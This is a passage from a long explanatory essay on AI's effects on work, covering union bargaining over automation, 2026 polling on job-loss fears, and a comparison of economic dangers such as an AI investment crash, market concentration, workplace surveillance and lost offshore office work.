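German and French firms with worker directors didn't invest less, but this is only partly reassuring, because their workers had too little power to give investors much reason to leave. Hyundai is more worrying, because it plans to start using Atlas robots in 2028 at its plant in Georgia, where the Korean union doesn't represent the workers and its contract can't keep the robots out. Hyundai had chosen Georgia before the strikes, so the union didn't cause that choice. Three weeks after the Korean vote, the company announced the opening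 of a centre there to train the robots, and it plans to use about 25,000 of them worldwide, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026).

Dockers are in a stronger position because nobody can move the port of New York to another country. Importers and their customers pay more if the contract keeps out machines that would make shipping cheaper.

### Do such deals only manage job losses?

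Trotskyists make the opposite complaint, that unions give away too much. World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) points out that Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs in a decade, so the 500 promised hires would restore about 5% of them. It considers the pledges worthless because they lie in the future. In *Socialism AI answers the New York Times*, the site's chatbot described consultation in the Nordic countries as "a negotiation over the terms of workers' own displacement". Its answer called for no one to lose a job to AI, for hours to fall as productivity rises, and for workers to control new technology.

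This is a fair description of most deals. Works councils and the unions behind the Hollywood contracts and the Hyundai agreement all accept the technology and bargain over its effects. The dockers' ban on full automation is the main exception. But managing job losses can matter a lot to a 58-year-old machinist who would otherwise be out of work. A rule against layoffs wouldn't help graduates who can't get hired, though, and most of AI's effect on jobs so far seems to have come through lower hiring.

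### Organising people whose jobs disappear

Every form of control described here needs employees. Natali argued in The New Republic in July 2026 that AI removes jobs before the people in them see themselves as a group that could organise. Steelworkers shared a workplace and an employer they could confront together, while programmers and analysts are more scattered, rarely think of themselves as labour, and tend to change their minds only after losing their jobs. Companies also stop hiring beginners, so the workers these professions lose aren't replaced. Natali would rather make displaced workers part-owners of the machines.

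The Hollywood writers show that people who work with words can organise effectively against AI, even though many of them are between jobs. But their union dates from the 1930s. Programmers would have to form one while employers needed fewer programmers, and in a country where few workers belong to a union.

Workers without a union still have some time to form one, because displacement has been slow so far. Employers have mostly cut hiring and kept their existing staff, so the experienced people who could found a union are still at work and hard to replace. But they may see little reason to organize while their own jobs seem safe, and they could lose their bargaining power before they feel threatened.

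Under Natali's alternative, displaced workers would still need political strength to win shares in AI companies, and scattered people with no union would struggle to gain that strength. They can still vote, so a law is a more realistic goal for them than a contract.

### What would settle it

Researchers would need to compare similar firms that introduce the same technology and differ only in how much say workers have. A law giving workers a binding vote on AI in firms with at least 500 employees could allow this comparison, because firms with 480 and 520 employees should otherwise be much alike.

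The study would have to follow job applicants and competitors' employees as well as the firms' own staff. If staff with a vote kept more jobs and pay while young people nearby found work as easily as before, worker control would have reduced the harm from automation. If every job saved meant one fewer vacancy, worker control would only have shifted the loss to job seekers. If firms whose staff had a vote shrank while their rivals grew, the protection wouldn't last.

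Hyundai may provide a rougher test sooner. If it uses the Atlas robot in both Georgia and South Korea, researchers can compare staffing, pay and injuries between the two places, and find out whether the workers beside the robot are allowed to change how it works.

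## What the public thinks about automation and jobs

Displaced workers without a union can still vote, and voters' beliefs about automation affect how governments respond to it. About seven in ten American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and about three in ten American workers worry that it will take their own. Both shares have risen quickly.

### The main polls of 2026

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, asked 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71% said fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% said more jobs, 10% expected not much difference and 14% weren't sure. Pew Research Center (2026) varied whether "more jobs" or "fewer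 jobs" came first, so the order of the answers can't explain the result.

Quinnipiac University in Connecticut got almost the same answer with a question that didn't specify a time period. It telephoned 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March and asked whether progress in AI would probably mean fewer job opportunities, more, or about the same number. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% expected fewer, up from 56% in April 2025. Of the 800 respondents who had jobs, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21%.

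Gallup asks workers about technology in general, not just AI. In September, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% worried technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The same poll in 2023 covered only 491 workers and asked about the near future, according to The Columbian's *U.S. workers fear tech could take jobs*. With about 500 workers in each year, chance could produce a change of roughly five points, so the seven-point rise is probably real. Quinnipiac found a nine-point rise on a similar question, which makes Gallup's result more convincing.

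In June, the polling company Ipsos asked a wider question for Reuters, about whether respondents worried that AI could put them or anyone in their household out of work. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% were worried and 37% were not. The poll covered 4,531 adults and had a margin of error of two points, according to *Over half of Americans fear AI job loss as public anxiety rises*.

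In October, Axios and the polling company CivicScience began a monthly index of feelings about AI, using an online poll of more than 7,300 adults between 1 and 26 October. The overall score was 41.8 out of 100, which is more negative than positive. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that positive answers led by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs. Many Americans therefore seem to expect what Sanders predicts, an economy that grows while needing fewer workers. The net scores don't show how many people are undecided, though. A 30-point lead could mean 50% against 20%, or 65% against 35%.

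### Fewer jobs, but not mine

People can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still feel safe in their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, people who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine in ten workers who expected to keep theirs. The survey questions also cover different periods. Pew asked about the next 20 years, by the end of which many of today's older workers will have retired.

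Timing can't be the whole explanation. In 2015 Pew found that 65% of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of today's human work within 50 years, but 80% of workers thought their own job would still exist in its current form by then. Some workers must have been too optimistic about their own jobs or too pessimistic about everyone else's. People know their own work in more detail, including the parts that would be hard to automate. A nurse knows how often she has to calm a frightened patient, but probably knows much less about what an accountant does.

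This confidence doesn't extend to all of AI's effects on them. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) found that people expected AI to do more harm than good, both to society and to themselves, over the next 20 years.

More people report worry when a poll asks about their household instead of only their own job, mainly because the question covers more people. If 30% of workers fear for their own job, and one partner's fear is unrelated to the other's, at least one partner is worried in 51% of two-earner couples. The Reuters poll found a similar share, 53%, though it also included parents' worries about children who live with them.

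The same effect is stronger when surveys ask about acquaintances. Berkowitz mentions an August survey of young adults in which more than a quarter said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. In Dixon's survey, about 3% of workers said they had lost one. If that is right, a person who knows ten workers has about a 26% chance of knowing at least one who lost a job to AI. The two surveys are consistent, although the first sounds far more alarming.

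### How wording changes the result

The Center Square's *70% of Americans 'concerned' AI will take jobs* (2026) reports that 36% of registered voters were very concerned and 34% somewhat concerned that AI could replace them at work. The combined 70% is more than twice Quinnipiac's 30%. But the chart of the results is titled "Concerns About AI Replacing Workers", so the 2,585 respondents may have been thinking of workers in general. Registered voters also include retired people, who have no job to lose. The 70% is better compared with polls about the whole country, where it is a typical result.

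In June, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,533 people to choose between two descriptions of AI's effect on work. Thirty percent chose the one in which AI would free up time from repetitive tasks and help people do more challenging ones, while 67% chose the one in which it would make work worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers to increase productivity". People who expect to lose their jobs and people who expect to keep them but work faster would both have to pick the second answer, so the question can't separate Sanders's fear from that of the critics who worry about control over work. It also offered no middle option.

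Quinnipiac's question about AI supervisors is a better measure of how people feel about being controlled by AI. 15% of Americans would be willing to have a job where an AI program assigned their tasks and set their schedule, and 80% would be unwilling. Far more people are unwilling to work under an AI supervisor than expect to lose their job to AI.

### Who is worried

The table shows Quinnipiac's results by group. The last column combines workers who were very concerned and somewhat concerned about their own job.

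| Group | Expect fewer job opportunities | Workers concerned about their own job |
|---|---|---|
| Generation Z (born 1997–2008) | 81% | 26% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 71% | 34% |
| Generation X (1965–1980) | 67% | 25% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 66% | 35% |
| Men | 65% | 23% |
| Women | 74% | 39% |
| Four-year college degree | 73% | 30% |
| No degree | 68% | 30% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 72% | 30% |
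| $50,000–100,000 | 76% | 32% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 71% | 31% |
| Over $200,000 | 63% | 21% |
| White-collar workers | 71% | 32% |
| Blue-collar workers | 73% | 22% |
| Republicans | 61% | 26% |
| Democrats | 78% | 24% |
| Independents | 73% | 34% |

Some of these groups contain only about 200 workers, so differences of less than about ten points in the last column could be due to chance.

The youngest adults are the most pessimistic about jobs in general, but those who have jobs are not unusually worried about their own. This fits the payroll data, which show employers hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI but not dismissing many more of them. Quinnipiac asked only employed people about their own job, so a graduate who can't find work is counted in the first column but not the second. Older people are concerned too. In a March Blue Rose Research poll of 2,716 people, 79% worried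 that AI would leave fewer opportunities for young people entering the workforce, according to Torre News' *Americans concerned over AI amid cost-of-living crisis*.

Young people's views have also changed fastest. McClain and Park report that the share of adults under 30 who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, while among people aged 65 and over it rose from 58% to 63%. Across 32 countries, people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) but also the most likely to be excited about it (56%), according to Ipsos (2026).

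Education no longer makes much difference to how much workers worry about technology replacing them. Those without a degree used to worry much more than graduates, but Gallup found in 2023 that graduates had nearly caught up. The timing suggests that ChatGPT, which can write and program but can't do physical work, changed graduates' minds. Da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* describes graduates as the most worried group in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, but Reuters found that worry was fairly even across education levels.

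High earners are less anxious about automation. They may expect to gain, since 62% of workers in households earning over $200,000 already use AI in their jobs, compared with 11% in households earning under $50,000. They are also more likely to own shares. Blue-collar workers seem less worried about their own jobs than white-collar workers, which is reasonable given how slowly robots have taken over physical work.

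Democrats are 17 percentage points more likely than Republicans to expect fewer job opportunities, but workers in the two parties are about equally worried about their own jobs. Party loyalty may influence people's view of the national economy more than their view of their own workplace. The Reuters/Ipsos poll does not fully fit this explanation, since 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans feared for someone in their household.

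### Why richer countries are gloomier

Pew extended its question to 37 countries in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). Across those countries, a median of 46% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, 9% expected more, 13% expected little difference and 25% were unsure, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). South Korea and Australia were the most pessimistic, both at 76%, followed by the United States. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected a gain (27%) than a loss (26%).

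Part of the difference comes from people who have no opinion. An earlier Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that awareness of AI rises with national income. People who have heard little about AI often answer "not sure". Leaving out the unsure raises the share expecting fewer jobs from 71% to about 83% in the United States and from 46% to about 68% in the median country, which narrows the gap from 25 points to 15. Similarly, within middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people are more pessimistic largely because fewer of them are unsure.

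The remaining gap may reflect real differences in risk. Rich countries have more office jobs, and today's AI can do more of that work than of other work. Their high wages also make some machines profitable that would lose money elsewhere. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* connects pessimism in advanced economies to fears about white-collar and entry-level jobs. Trust in government could matter too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most confident that their own governments can regulate it.

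People in poorer countries may still feel that their jobs are at risk. According to S&P Global (2026), 68% of internet users in India agreed that AI could replace their job, about the same as in South Korea (67%), and twice as many Indians as South Koreans agreed strongly. Internet users in India are probably richer and more urban than other Indians. It is also easier to agree that AI could replace a job than that it will.

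People can expect job losses and still like AI. South Korea ties for the largest share of people who expect fewer jobs, but more South Koreans are excited about AI than concerned, according to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the Pew survey. It also reports that in all 37 countries, more people expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. In the United States, 46% expect it to widen, many fewer than expect job losses, so the concentration of wealth, central to Sanders's argument, worries Americans less than job losses do.

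### Job loss among other worries

In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults, 71% were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently". Of the dangers listed in the poll, only political chaos worried more people, according to *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025). In a Pew survey, 71% said AI would make personal data less secure (The Next Web, 2026). GZERO Media lists job loss, loss of human control over AI, and misuse by criminals and other bad actors among the most common fears in an international poll by Public First.

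Job loss is therefore near the top, but these polls can't show that people consider it the main danger, because respondents can say they are concerned about everything on the list. Pollsters would learn more by asking people to divide a fixed budget among the dangers. Workers may also care more about other problems at work than about technology. In Gallup's 2023 poll, they worried most about losing benefits.

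### What people want done

Most Americans want more regulation of AI and slower development. Quinnipiac found that 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 59% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats. In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The Blue Rose poll found that 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses.

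Older polls asked about specific remedies. In 2017 Pew asked Americans about a future in which robots and computers could do many human jobs, and 85% favoured limiting machines to work that is dangerous or unhealthy for people. Fewer supported a guaranteed income (60%) or a limit on how many jobs a business could replace with machines (58%). Gallup and Northeastern University found the same year that 48% supported a basic income for people who lost their jobs to AI. Among those supporters, 80% wanted the companies that benefit from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46% would pay higher taxes themselves.

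The 85% figure shows public sympathy for workers more than support for any law that Congress could pass. Payroll work is neither dangerous nor unhealthy, so the rule would ban the software that replaced the four clerks, along with supermarket self-checkouts and most of the AI that half of American graduates now use at work. The question did not mention higher prices or lost convenience.

Retraining is popular with politicians, but Marius Busemeyer and Tobias Tober found in a study of 24 mostly rich countries that people who saw technology as a threat to their jobs preferred unemployment benefits. That is understandable, because people who lose their jobs still have to pay rent while they retrain.

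Support for a public stake in AI companies, such as the one in Sanders's bill, would depend partly on whom people trust to hold it. People don't much trust the present owners. In Quinnipiac's poll, 5% thought the people leading AI development represented their interests, 47% thought they didn't and 46% didn't know enough to say. But voters don't trust either party to handle AI well, according to an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters described by The Washington Times (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats, presumably the bill's most likely supporters, have also become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. That may change when a Democrat is president.

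### Does learning about automation change minds?

Researchers have tested whether fear of automation makes people favour redistribution by giving some randomly chosen people information about automation and comparing their views with everyone else's. If it did, politicians who wanted to tax AI companies would only need to publicise forecasts like the Senate staff's 97 million.

In three experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave American workers information about automation. It convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. In Spain, Aina Gallego and colleagues also found little sign that worried workers want more redistribution. Those workers were more likely to want governments to slow technological change.

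An experiment that finds no effect may have missed a small one. If it has 500 people in each group and about half of them support a policy, it will miss a real five-point change in support more often than not. A change of that size could still decide a close vote.

The economist Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave about 4,000 Americans information on inequality. People became much more likely to call inequality a serious problem, but their views on most taxes and benefits hardly changed, partly because they didn't trust the government to solve the problem. But support for the estate tax doubled when people learned how few families pay it.

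Supporters of a tax on AI companies might therefore persuade more people by explaining who would pay it than by describing how many jobs are at risk. This is a guess by analogy with the estate tax, which has nothing to do with automation. But most Americans already expect AI to destroy jobs, so another warning would tell them little new.

### Alliances across party lines

In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI (*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, large majorities of both parties were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 49% of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans.

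Politicians have formed alliances on this basis. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a law that would make large companies tell the Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI. An open letter in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence and listed people becoming economically obsolete among its concerns. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama and Joe Biden. The Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026 was another cross-party effort.

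These alliances mostly aim to restrict AI companies or make them disclose more. They will probably be harder to keep together over money. In Pew's 2017 survey, 86% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats wanted to limit machines to dangerous or unhealthy work, but only 38% of Republicans favoured a guaranteed income, compared with 77% of Democrats. The figures are old, and Trump's interest in public stakes suggests that Republican views on sharing AI's profits may be changing. Still, even if these alliances can slow automation, they may not agree on how to help the people it displaces.

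### What would settle it

Polls are good evidence that voters want governments to act, but not that the forecasts are right. Most respondents know less than economists do about how technology affects employment, and even economists disagree about it. Respondents' fear also rose during a year when American unemployment fell.

Workers know things about their own workplaces that economists don't. Researchers could ask the same people every year how likely they are to lose their job to AI within two years, then compare the answers with employment records, which the Danish study of chatbots also used. If people who gave a 30% chance lost their jobs about 30% of the time, their fears would be a useful early warning.

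Those fears could also affect the labour market directly. If young people avoid programming because they expect AI to take the jobs, fewer of them will become programmers even if employers want as many as before. Surveys of students' career choices would help show how much of the fall in employment in exposed occupations came from employers hiring less and how much from students choosing other careers.

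Pollsters have to mention the costs of policies to find out which ones people would accept. They could ask whether voters would accept 5% higher prices in return for a limit on automation, or whether they would still want a public stake if its payments could halve in a crash.

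## Whether other economic dangers of AI are greater

Polls show that many Americans fear AI will take jobs, but they don't show whether other economic dangers of AI will hurt them more. Anyone who calls mass displacement the central economic threat has to compare it with the others. That comparison depends on how many people each danger harms and how badly, how likely it is, how hard it would be to reverse, and whether it causes or worsens other dangers.

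An invented example combines the first three. A crash that put 8 million Americans out of work for four years would mean 32 million lost years of work. If the crash is 40% likely, the expected loss is about 13 million years. Displacement that put 40 million people out of work for twenty years would mean 800 million lost years, so it would outrank the crash even if it were only 2% likely. If displacement instead put 5 million people out of work for five years, it would have to be more than 50% likely to outrank the crash.

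### A crash in AI investment

AI companies account for about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Companies in the index account for about half the value of the world's listed shares, so the AI companies account for roughly a quarter of that value. Some of them, such as Google's parent Alphabet, also have large businesses that don't depend on AI.

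Their prices can fall quickly. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). After a rally on 23 November, the American stock market was still $5 trillion below its peak (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*). The economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimated that households change their yearly spending by about three cents for each dollar of share value they gain or lose. If American households bore the whole $5 trillion loss, they would spend about $150 billion less a year, which is just under 0.5% of national output. That alone probably wouldn't cause a recession.

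Debt could do more damage, because borrowers have to repay it even if AI disappoints. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that borrowing for advanced computing passed $680 billion by October, five times the total for 2023. The Federal Reserve also counted more than $3 trillion of commitments that seven technology companies don't record as debt. These include leases that haven't started, contracts to pay for things whether or not the company uses them, and guarantees of equipment's future value. The total is a maximum, so it isn't comparable with ordinary debt. Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank put such commitments above $4 trillion for a slightly different group of companies.

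Suppose a cloud company promises a developer $1 billion a year for ten years to rent a data centre, and the developer borrows $6 billion against that promise. If demand is lower than expected, the cloud company must keep paying for a building it doesn't need. If the cloud company can't pay, the developer may default, leaving its lender, perhaps a bank or a life insurer, with the loss. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers and related borrowers.

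It is also hard to know how much of the demand is real. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on its chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid anything. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund review of 14 such circular deals. Investors and lenders provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

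The Bank of England modelled a 45% fall in American share prices over six quarters and a sharp rise in companies' borrowing costs. In this scenario, British output fell by 2.2 percentage points, about half of it because credit became more expensive. British banks had already passed tests of comparable severity. The United States would presumably suffer more, since the crash would start there. After the 2008 financial crisis, American employers cut 8.7 million jobs, and employment did not recover until 2014.

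The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compared the AI boom with the canal, railway and dotcom booms (许, *“央行中的央行”拉响AI泡沫警报*). All three began with a real technical breakthrough and ended in recession. Households now own more shares relative to their income than during those booms, so a crash could reduce spending more. However, large cloud companies have needed to borrow less because of their strong cash flows (Yicai, *美联储重磅报告*, 2026), though those cash flows are shrinking. In November the Bank of England found that recent market swings had spread little to other markets.

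Forecasts of a crash and of mass displacement partly conflict. If AI replaces few workers, its customers save little in wages and can pay AI companies less, so investors lose money. But both could happen. The European Central Bank thinks a debt-financed boom could bring overcapacity and losses even if AI transforms the economy, according to CFi.CN. Competition could make AI so cheap that the payroll bureau replaces its clerks while the company that develops its software goes bankrupt. Sanders's public fund would then hold nearly worthless shares when displaced workers needed the money.

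A crash would slow the construction of data centres, which would delay some automation. It could also speed up the use of existing AI, because others could buy bankrupt companies' chips cheaply and struggling employers would look for ways to cut costs. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that since the 1980s, the United States has lost routine jobs mostly during recessions, and those jobs haven't come back.

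### Market power in chips, cloud and models

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025. According to CNA's *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector concerns* (2026), Nvidia also finances data centres built around its own chips, which could make it harder for rivals to win these data centres as customers. This concentration also makes a crash more likely. AI shares fell around the world in November when Nvidia's chief executive resigned, although he returned eleven days later.

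The market for models is more competitive than the markets for chips and cloud computing. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the best models are nearly interchangeable, and that open-source and Chinese developers give away models only a few months behind them. This competition limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. It limits chip makers and cloud companies less, because most users of a large free model still need chips or a cloud service to run it.

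A dominant AI supplier can charge more when its AI saves more in wages, but high prices can also prevent displacement. Suppose an AI system would save one firm £120,000 a year in wages and another £50,000. If competing suppliers charge £30,000, both firms automate. A monopolist that has to charge everyone the same price earns more by selling to the first firm for nearly £120,000 than to both for nearly £50,000 each, so the second firm keeps its workers. Breaking up the monopoly would lower the price, and those workers would lose their jobs.

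Even if AI displaced no workers, a monopoly would overcharge customers and make it hard for new companies to compete. Governments can break up monopolies, though slowly. The United States sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974 and broke it up in 1984. Breaking up the chipmaker TSMC would be harder, because most of its factories are in Taiwan and no other company can quickly match them.

### Surveillance of the workers who remain

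Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct, monitor or evaluate workers. In a survey of managers that the OECD published in 2025, 90% of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition includes simple scheduling software, so AI doesn't necessarily supervise most workers, but the figures do show that far more people already face this danger than have lost a job to AI.

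The average harm seems moderate. Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined studies of about 23,000 workers and found that electronic monitoring slightly increased stress and didn't improve performance. Gordon Burtch and colleagues found that Amazon warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries than those without, but 77% more minor injuries. Robots took over some dangerous work, but people beside them had to work faster and repeat the same movements more often.

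Losing control over working hours can matter a great deal to people. The economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered applicants for call-centre jobs different combinations of pay and conditions. The average applicant would give up 20% of pay to avoid a schedule that the employer set at a week's notice. By that measure, imposing such schedules on 10 million people is as bad as taking the entire pay of 2 million. This probably overstates the relative harm of the schedules, since losing a whole income does more harm per dollar than losing part of one.

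Surveillance and displacement can't affect the same job at the same time, because software can't monitor a worker it has replaced. But surveillance can lead to displacement if Pasquinelli is right that employers measure work before they automate it. Workers who fear replacement are also less likely to object to monitoring. Surveillance is the easiest of these dangers to reverse, since an employer can switch the software off, and a law or union contract can require this.

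### Poorer countries that sell office work

India's technology industry employed about 5.8 million people in 2025. In the Philippines, outsourced services employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and brought in revenue equal to about 8% of national output. Both industries were still growing. Such industries can make countries richer without as many factories as South Korea or China built, but much of their work consists of conversations, documents and code, which AI handles well.

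Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. If the number of problems stayed the same, the employer would need about 13% fewer agents. But an assistant that quickly makes beginners more productive could help Filipino workers win harder work from richer countries.

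Low wages give offshore workers some protection from automation. A system that costs $15,000 a year can profitably replace an American who costs $40,000, but not a Filipino who costs $10,000. However, companies have usually written down the procedures for work they send abroad, which makes that work easier to automate once the technology is cheap enough.

Mass displacement in another country is the same kind of danger Sanders warns about, but it could be harder to repair. An American who loses a job can vote for a tax on AI companies, but a call-centre worker in Manila can't, and Sanders's fund would pay her nothing. Her government would lose the income tax she paid, while the AI company's profits went abroad.

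### The cost of adopting AI too slowly

Many economists and business groups worry more that AI will spread too slowly. If AI could raise American growth from 2% to 3% a year, a five-year delay would leave output about 5% lower in every later year than it would otherwise have been. At the economy's present size, that is about $1.6 trillion a year, or $4,700 per person. The cost is much smaller if AI adds less. Jones and Tonetti expect it to raise output by only 4% in total by 2040, so never adopting AI would cost less in that year than the five-year delay in this example.

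Slow growth would also make it harder for governments to help people. Investors expect AI to make public debts more manageable, according to the Bank of England's July report. If a government's debt equals a year of national output, each percentage point of lost growth raises the debt by about one per cent of output a year, unless the government taxes more, spends less or pays lower interest.

Where AI replaces workers, slow adoption would delay displacement, so reducing one danger would worsen the other. Where AI mainly assists workers, a country could speed up adoption without displacing many people. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that markets could react badly to disappointing news about adoption, so successfully slowing AI to protect jobs could help trigger a crash.

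A country that delays adopting AI may find it cheaper and more reliable later, but it can't recover everything it missed in the meantime. For example, faster growth later doesn't help a patient who died before AI could help develop a treatment.

### How they rank

| Danger | Harm | Likelihood | Reversibility | Effect on other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass displacement | Whole incomes, possibly for most workers | Low in the next few years, disputed after that | Very hard if workers lose their bargaining power | Makes surveillance and market power worse |
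| Investment crash | Millions of jobs and many people's savings | Substantial in the next few years | Usually takes several years | Slows new AI but may speed up layoffs |
| Market power | Higher prices for nearly everyone | Already present in chips and cloud | Slow, but governments have done it | Affects who gains from AI and makes a crash likelier |
| Surveillance | Stress and less freedom for many workers | Already common | Easiest to reverse | Can help employers automate jobs |
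| Lost outsourcing | Millions of jobs and a route out of poverty | Substantial if AI keeps improving | Hard, since victims can't tax AI's owners | Few effects on richer countries |
| Slow adoption | Small losses for nearly everyone, growing over time | Substantial | Partly reversible | Delays displacement but could cause a crash |

Over the next two or three years, a crash is probably the greatest danger. The debts already exist, whereas employers would have to replace workers much faster than they do now to cause comparable job losses. Over twenty years, the ranking depends mainly on what AI will be able to do. If it can do most paid work cheaply, mass displacement is the worst danger by a wide margin, because it could harm the most people and be the hardest to reverse. If it remains mostly an assistant, surveillance and market power will affect far more people than displacement.

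Better forecasts wouldn't settle every disagreement. People who care equally about workers everywhere will rank the loss of outsourced work much higher than a senator who answers to American voters will. People who highly value freedom at work may think a closely monitored job is nearly as bad as a badly paid one.

Values matter most in the choice between displacement and slow growth. Suppose fast adoption adds $1.6 trillion a year to American output, but ten million people lose jobs that pay the median wage of $49,500. They lose about $500 billion a year in total, so the country is richer overall. Someone who thinks a dollar matters more than three times as much to a displaced worker as to the people who gain would still prefer slower adoption. Permanently taxing away about a third of the gain and paying it to the displaced workers could replace all their wages and remove the conflict.
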